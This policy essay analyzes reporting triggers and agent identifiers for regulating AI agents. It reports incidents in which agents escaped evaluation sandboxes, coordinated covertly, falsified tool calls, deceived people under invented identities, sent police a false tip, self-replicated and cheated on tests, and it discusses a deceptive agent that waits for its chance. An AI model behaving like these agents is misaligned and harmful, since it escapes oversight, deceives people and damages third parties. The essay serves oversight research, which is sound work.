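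### Who else could carry a duty

Since the developer of an open-weight model is rarely the first to see a hazard, a lawmaker has to look for whoever is.

The operator is the obvious candidate to report incidents, since only the operator knows what the agent had permission to do. ARI proposed in 2024 that businesses using AI systems should be able to report incidents and hazards voluntarily alongside developers. A binding duty to report would be reasonable for a business such as the accounting firm, which has an address, accounts and something to lose, but it would work badly for an anonymous hobbyist.

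A duty to report is also of little use without records. The AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems, kept for at least six months. But Pustozerova and colleagues note that the Act does not specify what the logs must record about tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or tasks delegated to other agents. They add that six months may pass before anyone recognizes an attack that builds slowly.

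Cloud hosts know less about an agent's purpose, but they can preserve evidence and switch off a machine. MJ Rathbun ran on a rented server, presumably from a commercial host. If the law required hosts to keep a copy of a server after a credible complaint, the agent's logs might have survived. The complaint would have had to reach the right host within about a week. GitHub could have helped identify the host, because a website can normally see the network address from which an account connects. Hosts should not have to search every customer's files for misbehaving agents, which would be expensive and intrusive. A preservation rule for hosts would also not cover an agent running on a laptop at home.

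Platforms where agents act can see accounts and public conduct across many projects. GitHub's public record is the main surviving evidence in Shambaugh's case, partly because he asked its staff not to delete the agent's account. A law could require platforms to preserve an account's records after a complaint and to forward the complaint to the operator. The makers of free agent software are in a weaker position because they may not know who is using the program once people have copied it to their own machines.

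Victims notice the harm but may not know that an agent caused it. In the UK AI Security Institute's case, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas named Sinan Can Demir warned the maintainer about the malicious code, and the agent argued with him under two of its invented identities. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he did not realize he was arguing with an AI, and he began to doubt his conclusion before he tested the code and confirmed it. He would have had no reason to fill out a form for reporting AI incidents. The Institute identified the agent because it recognized it as its own.

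Coming forward can also harm victims. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* says Shambaugh told his story at "tremendous cost to his privacy". Some of the press coverage then included quotations that an AI had made up. Victims should therefore have a right to report in confidence, but no duty to report. An office that receives such a report should also be required to read it, which California's is not.

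### What agent identifiers would add

An agent identifier is a label that an agent presents when it uses an outside service. In a simple version, the operator registers with a trusted registry and receives a number and a secret digital key. The agent signs its requests with the key so a website can check that the number is genuine. The website receives only the number, while the registry keeps the operator's name on file and reveals it only when a court or another authority with the legal power demands it.

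Such a system would serve GovAI's aim of tracing agents more reliably. With it, Shambaugh could have sent a complaint to MJ Rathbun's operator on the first day without learning the operator's identity. Model providers could have recognized which requests came from the same agent and compared them. An authority could have counted the agent's acts on different sites as a cluster.

Identifiers are least useful for the agents people fear most, such as worms, because someone releasing a worm would not register it. Hugging Face could not at first tell which model had attacked it, but an identifier might not have helped. OpenAI's agents were using stolen credentials, and an agent that steals credentials may well omit its own identifier. Websites could refuse agents without an identifier, but an agent can pretend to be a person, as the one that argued with Demir did. People also pretend to be agents,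 and Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study which estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54 percent of the activity on Moltbook, a site meant for agents.

Someone could also steal a genuine identifier. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), warned that some people had exposed the control page of their agent software to the internet. Outsiders could then read every credential the agent used, including its signing keys, and impersonate the operator. An identifier signed with a stolen key would point investigators to the wrong person. Authorities should therefore treat an identifier as a lead rather than as proof of who was responsible.

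The privacy objection is serious. A registry linking agents to people would show who runs which agent, and combined with websites' records it could reveal a lot about what those people read, buy and write. It would attract hackers and governments that want to find their critics. According to O'Reilly, the owners of misconfigured agents were already exposing months of private messages, so requiring everyone to keep longer logs would give thieves more to steal. Keeping the names separate from the activity records, and requiring a court order to connect them, would reduce this risk but not remove it.

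Registration also takes time. If 200,000 hobbyists each spent an hour on it, that would add up to about a year of full-time work for a hundred people, and most of their agents would never cause trouble. Large companies could spare the time more easily than volunteers, some of whom would ignore the rule.

The law could avoid much of this burden by requiring identifiers only for agents that publish, spend money or open accounts on other people's services without a person approving each step. Someone whose agent sorts photographs on a home computer would not have to register it, while the operator of MJ Rathbun would have needed an identifier before the agent submitted its first code change.

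## Whether observed behavior gives warning in time

A behavior-based trigger can prevent serious harm only if people notice an agent's act, report it and respond before the harm becomes irreversible:

D + R + A < T

D is the detection delay, R is the time taken to report, and A is the time from the report to an effective response. T is the time from the agent's first visible act to irreversible harm. If the company running the agent can stop it without waiting for an authority, the total delay no longer includes R.

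D has often been the longest of the three delays. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic took 72 days to discover its model's false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police (D) and another nine days to tell them (R). The tip did no damage because the police department's system flagged it as spam and homicide investigators never saw it. If they had seen it, they could have spent more than two months looking for a witness who did not exist. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security firm Mitiga, reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent breached the Medicare portal. OpenAI had known for about a month by then, so D was probably seven or eight weeks.

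T depends on which act people treat as the first warning. The table lists three events before the attack on Hugging Face and the time from each until data first left the company's servers on July 11. The last column gives the longest deadline, among those in the laws and bills described earlier, that would have required a report before then.

| Possible first warning | Time left | Longest deadline that fits |
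|---|---|---|
| May 26: OpenAI staff notice the message board | 46 days | 15 days |
| June 27: responders find agents exchanging messages | 14 days | 7 days |
| July 8: agents get back onto the internet | About 3 days | 24 hours |

This is the best case, because no law clearly covered any of these events and OpenAI had no alarm on July 8. A report must also leave officials time to respond. If OpenAI had reported the June 27 findings after seven days and officials had taken another week to act, they would not have acted until the day the data leaked.

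Once the agents were running code inside Hugging Face, they needed less than thirteen hours to gain administrator access. No reporting deadline would have helped by then, so the response has to be ready in advance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that some of the more than 400 participants at a federal workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the federal guidance on control incidents, recommends a written policy that sets a response for each defined scenario and software that enforces it automatically. The guidance also calls for companies to score the severity of incidents, but leaves a common scoring method for future work.

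### If the agent copies itself

Delay is more costly when an agent can replicate. Suppose the number of copies doubles every 12 hours:

copies after t hours = 2^(t/12)

If the number of copies doubles every 12 hours, one copy becomes 4 after 24 hours, 64 after 72 hours, and 2^30, or about a billion, after 15 days. The agent would run out of machines long before then. If it could break into a million machines, it would occupy all of them after about 20 doublings, or ten days. At that point, a developer that discovered the first copy immediately would still have five days to file its report in California.

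Hours matter for self-replication. If the number of copies doubles every 12 hours, responders who act after one day have 4 machines to clean up, instead of 64 after three days. The 12-hour doubling time is an assumption, and real agents may spread more slowly, partly because a large model can run only on powerful machines. The Toronto worm gained elevated access to about 23 machines, which is between four and five doublings from a single machine. If that took the full seven days, the average doubling time was about a day and a half. However, the worm was running out of targets on a network of 33 machines, and it may not have had a working copy on every machine it could access.

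How quickly responders can stop an agent depends on where its model runs. If every copy of the agent calls a hosted model, the provider can stop a thousand copies as easily as one by cutting off their access. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) quotes Frank Teruel, an executive at the security company Arkose Labs, on why this fails for open-weight models: developers can add protective filters to models they host, but not to copies that people have already downloaded. Responders would have to clean infected machines one by one, so early detection would matter even more.

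### Whether small incidents precede large ones

A trigger also works only if something noticeable happens before the disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has studied such events since 1979, when it started its Accident Sequence Precursor program shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. A precursor is an event that could have led to reactor core damage if other things had also gone wrong. NRC analysts score each precursor by the probability that core damage would have followed, given what had already happened.

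Suppose a plant loses outside power and one of its two backup generators fails to start. If the other generator has a 2 percent chance of failing, and there is then a 10 percent chance that operators do not restore power in time, the score is

0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002

According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an event is generally a precursor if it scores at least one in a million and a significant precursor if it scores at least one in a thousand. This example would be a significant precursor even though nothing was damaged. If equipment was broken for a while but nothing put the reactor under stress, analysts instead calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage during that period.

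The method can show how close a harmless outcome came to disaster. Workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama kept a 1975 fire from damaging the reactor core, but they relied on improvised repairs that a single mistake could have undone. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later estimated a 39 percent chance of core damage if another fire disabled as much equipment.

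The method also helps officials cope with large numbers of reports. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes the program's first study, which examined about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors, or about one in 115. Analysts used these precursors to estimate that severe core damage would occur about once in 430 years of operating a single reactor. The NRC now screens out about 85 percent of reports before detailed analysis.

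An analyst could score the message board at OpenAI in the same way. Suppose the agents had a 30 percent chance of getting back onto the internet after a repair, a 20 percent chance of then attacking an outsider, and a 30 percent chance of causing serious harm before anyone stopped them. The score would be 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 1.8 percent, but these probabilities are guesses. If each could be three times too high or too low, the true score could be between 0.07 and 49 percent. Even 0.07 percent is far above the nuclear threshold for a precursor, although the harm would probably be much smaller than a reactor accident. The method can therefore justify taking the message board seriously, even though it doesn't give a reliable number.

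Nuclear engineers can estimate such probabilities better because they have decades of failure data on similar equipment. Even there, Sattison describes a tradeoff between a risk model specific to one plant, which has too little operating data behind it, and a generic model, which yields less insight. AI developers replace their models every few months, which makes the shortage of data worse. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that analysts have accounted for any connection between failures. Unlike a broken pump, an agent can look for a weakness in the next safety system, and under the federal guidance, companies should expect agents to find and exploit such weaknesses frequently.

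The NRC also receives far better information than any AI authority. The law requires plants to report failures of safety functions, and permanent inspectors work at every plant. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". But the NRC's full analysis of events is slow. It skipped the events of 1982 and 1983 to catch up with newer ones and did not finish analyzing them until 1997. In a separate process, the NRC assesses risk within several days of an event to decide how closely to inspect the plant. An AI authority would need a similarly fast process for current incidents, and could use the slower analysis to improve its rules.

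### Accident triangles and misread near misses

Nuclear analysts look for events that could lead to one particular disaster. A simpler and more popular theory is that minor accidents in general predict major ones. Heinrich claimed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Safety managers drew these ratios as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing the minor accidents at its base would also reduce the deaths at its top.

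Critics object that minor and major accidents often have different causes. Managers at a refinery can learn little about the pressure in its tanks from a drop in slips and cuts. BP's refinery in Texas City had a good record on personal injuries before an explosion there killed 15 people in 2005.

This objection also applies to agents. A drop in the number of agents that open a forbidden website doesn't show that an agent is less likely to steal a model's weights. The message board was a better warning because the later attack used the same capability and the same gap in OpenAI's controls. In both cases, agents that were supposed to work separately cooperated through a shared server. A trigger should therefore group incidents by how they happened rather than rely on a total count of minor violations.

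People may also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) describes an experiment in which participants judged the manager of a spacecraft project, whose decisions were the same in every version while the outcome varied. Participants rated the manager almost as highly when only luck had prevented failure as when the mission had simply succeeded, and lower when it had failed.

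This finding applies to AI agents more directly than the nuclear statistics do, because people decide how to respond to an agent's near miss. Anthropic wrote that the false police tip and similar incidents "had minimal real-world impact". That is true, but the spam filter that stopped the tip was not one of Anthropic's safeguards. A reporting form could help prevent this mistake by asking what prevented the harm and whether it would do so again.

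### An agent that waits

The most serious objection to behavior-based triggers is that a capable, deceptive agent may give no warning. If it understands that people will restrict it for misbehaving, it has a reason to behave well until it can misbehave successfully. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) calls the moment such a system stops behaving well the "treacherous turn". In the timing condition, T would be close to zero, because the first visible act would also be the harmful one.

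A clean record would not rule out an agent of this kind. Suppose officials put the chance that an agent is safe at 90 percent, that it would misbehave carelessly at 8 percent, and that it is waiting to misbehave at 2 percent. A careless agent has a 1 percent chance of completing a long trial without an incident, while a safe or waiting agent is certain to do so. After a clean trial, the chance that the agent is unsafe falls from 10 percent to about 2.3 percent, nearly all of it the chance that the agent is waiting. A longer trial would hardly reduce this remaining risk.

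Earlier, weaker systems may reveal a dangerous tendency before any system can hide it well. The events of 2026 offer some support for this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly about what they were doing, and their attempts to falsify tool calls were crude. Even if later models behaved perfectly, these records would still give developers a reason for suspicion. But the records cover only agents that were caught, so they cannot rule out that others hid successfully. Cheating on a test also differs from waiting for a chance to escape, and a developer might train away the visible cheating while leaving a more dangerous tendency in place.

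Testing before release covers part of the gap, because testers can offer an agent a false opportunity to misbehave. An agent that plans to wait would have to recognize every false opportunity. If it recognized 95 percent of them, and its mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 60 tests would be

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

That would make testing very effective, but the mistakes may not be independent. If all 60 tests contain the same clue, an agent that notices it once may pass them all. Models already consider whether their surroundings are real. The Claude model that published a malicious package wrongly decided that the live internet was staged. Other models could behave well in the real world because they suspect a test, but developers can't count on that.

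Tests also help only if someone acts on them. About a month before the attack, METR reportedly found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any model it had measured. This showed that at least one of the models involved had a strong tendency to cheat, but it was not a direct warning about the other attacking agents, since only about 5 percent of them used GPT-5.6 Sol.

None of these replies fully answers the objection. They make it less likely that an agent will give no warning, and a trigger would still catch careless agents. Protection against an agent that gives no warning has to come from limits on what it can access, applied whether or not it has ever misbehaved.

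### The case against acting early

Early triggers also have drawbacks. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the real lesson of the Hugging Face breach is how self-serving hype steers regulators toward the wrong fixes, not that AI "went rogue". A company may benefit from a frightening account of its own model because the account also advertises the model's power. The National (2026) reports accusations that AI companies generate panic for this purpose.

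The details of some incidents support Klonick. According to PBS, Anthropic said Claude broke into three organizations with "basic techniques" such as exploiting weak passwords. Stronger passwords and correctly configured tests might have prevented those breaches without any new rule about agents. But a trigger can apply even if no agent went rogue. A report on one of these breaches would have revealed the misconfigured test, and the developer could have fixed it before the next breach.

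A broad trigger would also affect many harmless products. Matias and Zhang write that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, many of them for finance and business operations. The Philadelphia incident shows how easily a broad trigger could cover an ordinary product. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude's instructions "did not rule out form submissions". If developers had to report every submission made without explicit permission, the maker of a simple browser assistant might spend more time on reports than on the assistant. A rule limited to submissions that deceive someone or reach an emergency service would cover the police tip but exclude most restaurant bookings.

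There is also little evidence to support detailed rules. TechRadar counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized actions disclosed by four laboratories between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. All of them come from training or evaluation, so they are weak evidence about the products customers use. A legislature that wrote precise thresholds into law now could be stuck with them after the agents had changed.

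Nuclear regulators avoided this by starting with expert judgment and adding a numerical cutoff later. The precursor program's first criteria were only guidelines for experienced reviewers. Analysts first used a numerical cutoff when they studied the events of 1987, eight years after the program began, and have revised the screening criteria since. Their experience supports Arnold and Llerena's suggestion that regulators should be able to revise the list of reportable AI events.

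### Whether warnings changed conduct in 2026

A timely warning helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff did not stop the agents after the warnings of May and June. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* quotes an August letter in which state attorneys general cited reports of several "red flags" inside OpenAI, including an agent's notes on how its successors could get out of the company's systems. The essay points out that the officials could also have known of the danger, because escape attempts and AI-run hacking were already public knowledge. It asks what makes the people who can act on an incident take it seriously.

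The attack on Hugging Face served as a warning, at least to other developers. After OpenAI disclosed it, Anthropic reviewed around 141,000 evaluation runs and found three breaches of its own, or about one in 47,000 runs, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*. Neither Anthropic nor the affected organizations had detected these breaches at the time, so they might have stayed hidden without OpenAI's disclosure.

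However, the search was too narrow. Anthropic had reviewed transcripts of cybersecurity tests, but the false police tip came from a model practicing tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic found the tip two months later, then turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". This was a clear change in conduct, but it came only after the company's second set of incidents.

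It is also unclear whether Anthropic missed earlier signs. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner Irregular had seen unexpected network traffic before July 23, and who was responsible for reviewing the logs. According to the letter, Anthropic had not answered this question the first time. If someone did see the traffic, the problem was much like OpenAI's in June, but better judgment would not have helped if nobody was reading the logs.

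A warning can also come too late because nobody knows whose agents are responsible. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that the May attack on RubyGems involved hundreds of packages and forced the registry to suspend new registrations. The disruption was visible immediately, but researchers took months to link it to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI disputes part of their account. If researchers had made the link sooner, OpenAI might have faced questions about the incident before July.

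Politicians reacted more slowly than developers. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* observed soon after the attack that few people seemed ready to acknowledge its implications. *Бунт алгоритмів* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ, reports that the wider reaction came several weeks later and grew rapidly, with as many new AI acts, bills and lawsuits in September and October as in several previous years.

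Much of this activity had not become binding law in the United States. In September, the sponsors of the three state laws called the attack a "warning shot," but KTVU reports that they asked AI companies to negotiate a pacing agreement because they expected AI to advance faster than government could act. In October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill that would expose the builders and operators of agents to civil and criminal liability. On November 18, two other senators were still asking the White House for strong security standards for autonomous agents, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026).

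The year's events suggest that a public incident with a named victim can change a developer's practices within weeks, while an internal warning may change nothing. The evidence that these changes last is weaker. OpenAI paused training after the July attack, but another of its models escaped to the internet in September. The incidents also led to lawsuits, investigations and bad publicity, whose effects are hard to separate from those of the incidents themselves.

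### Comparing the three kinds of rule

Compute thresholds, capability tests and behavior-based triggers apply at different times and fail in different ways.

| | Compute threshold | Capability test | Behavior-based trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest use | Before training | Once there is a model to test | After someone detects an act |
| Evidence | Planned or actual training operations | What the model can do in a test | What the agent did |
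| Main blind spots | Capable small models, and all conduct | Abilities the test fails to draw out, and risks that develop during long tasks | Agents that nobody watches or that wait |
| Typical false alarm | A large but harmless model | A capable model that behaves well | An innocent act that resembles misconduct |

The Hugging Face attack shows why a model's size is a poor guide to its behavior. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an internal model involved in the attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. A compute threshold would probably have treated the two models alike, even though the internal model accounted for about 95 percent of the attacking agents.

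Capability tests come closer to measuring the danger, but the attack began during one, so such tests need a behavior-based trigger too. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) quotes Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor, who says OpenAI relied on an assessment of the model's intent made at the start of the test. He argues that a long task can create new risks as the agent gains capabilities, and that each such change should prompt a decision about whether the task may continue.

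A compute threshold would probably not have helped with the Toronto worm, because the model was too small. A capability test before release might have shown that the model could direct a worm. A behavior-based trigger would have applied only after the worm reached its first victim, when nobody could recall the model. For the false police tip, a capability test would have revealed nothing unusual, because nearly any model that can use a browser can fill out a form. But a trigger based on deceptive messages to outsiders would have applied as soon as somebody read the log.

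A developer can use an early measure to decide how closely to watch a model and how fast the response must be. For instance, a company might review a weak agent's logs once a week but require automatic suspension for one that has shown in tests that it can break into other machines. Some acts, such as publishing the design of a biological weapon, do their damage immediately, so T is zero and no trigger can be fast enough. For these acts, the safeguards have to be in place before the agent starts work, so the duty to install them has to be based on a compute threshold or a capability test.
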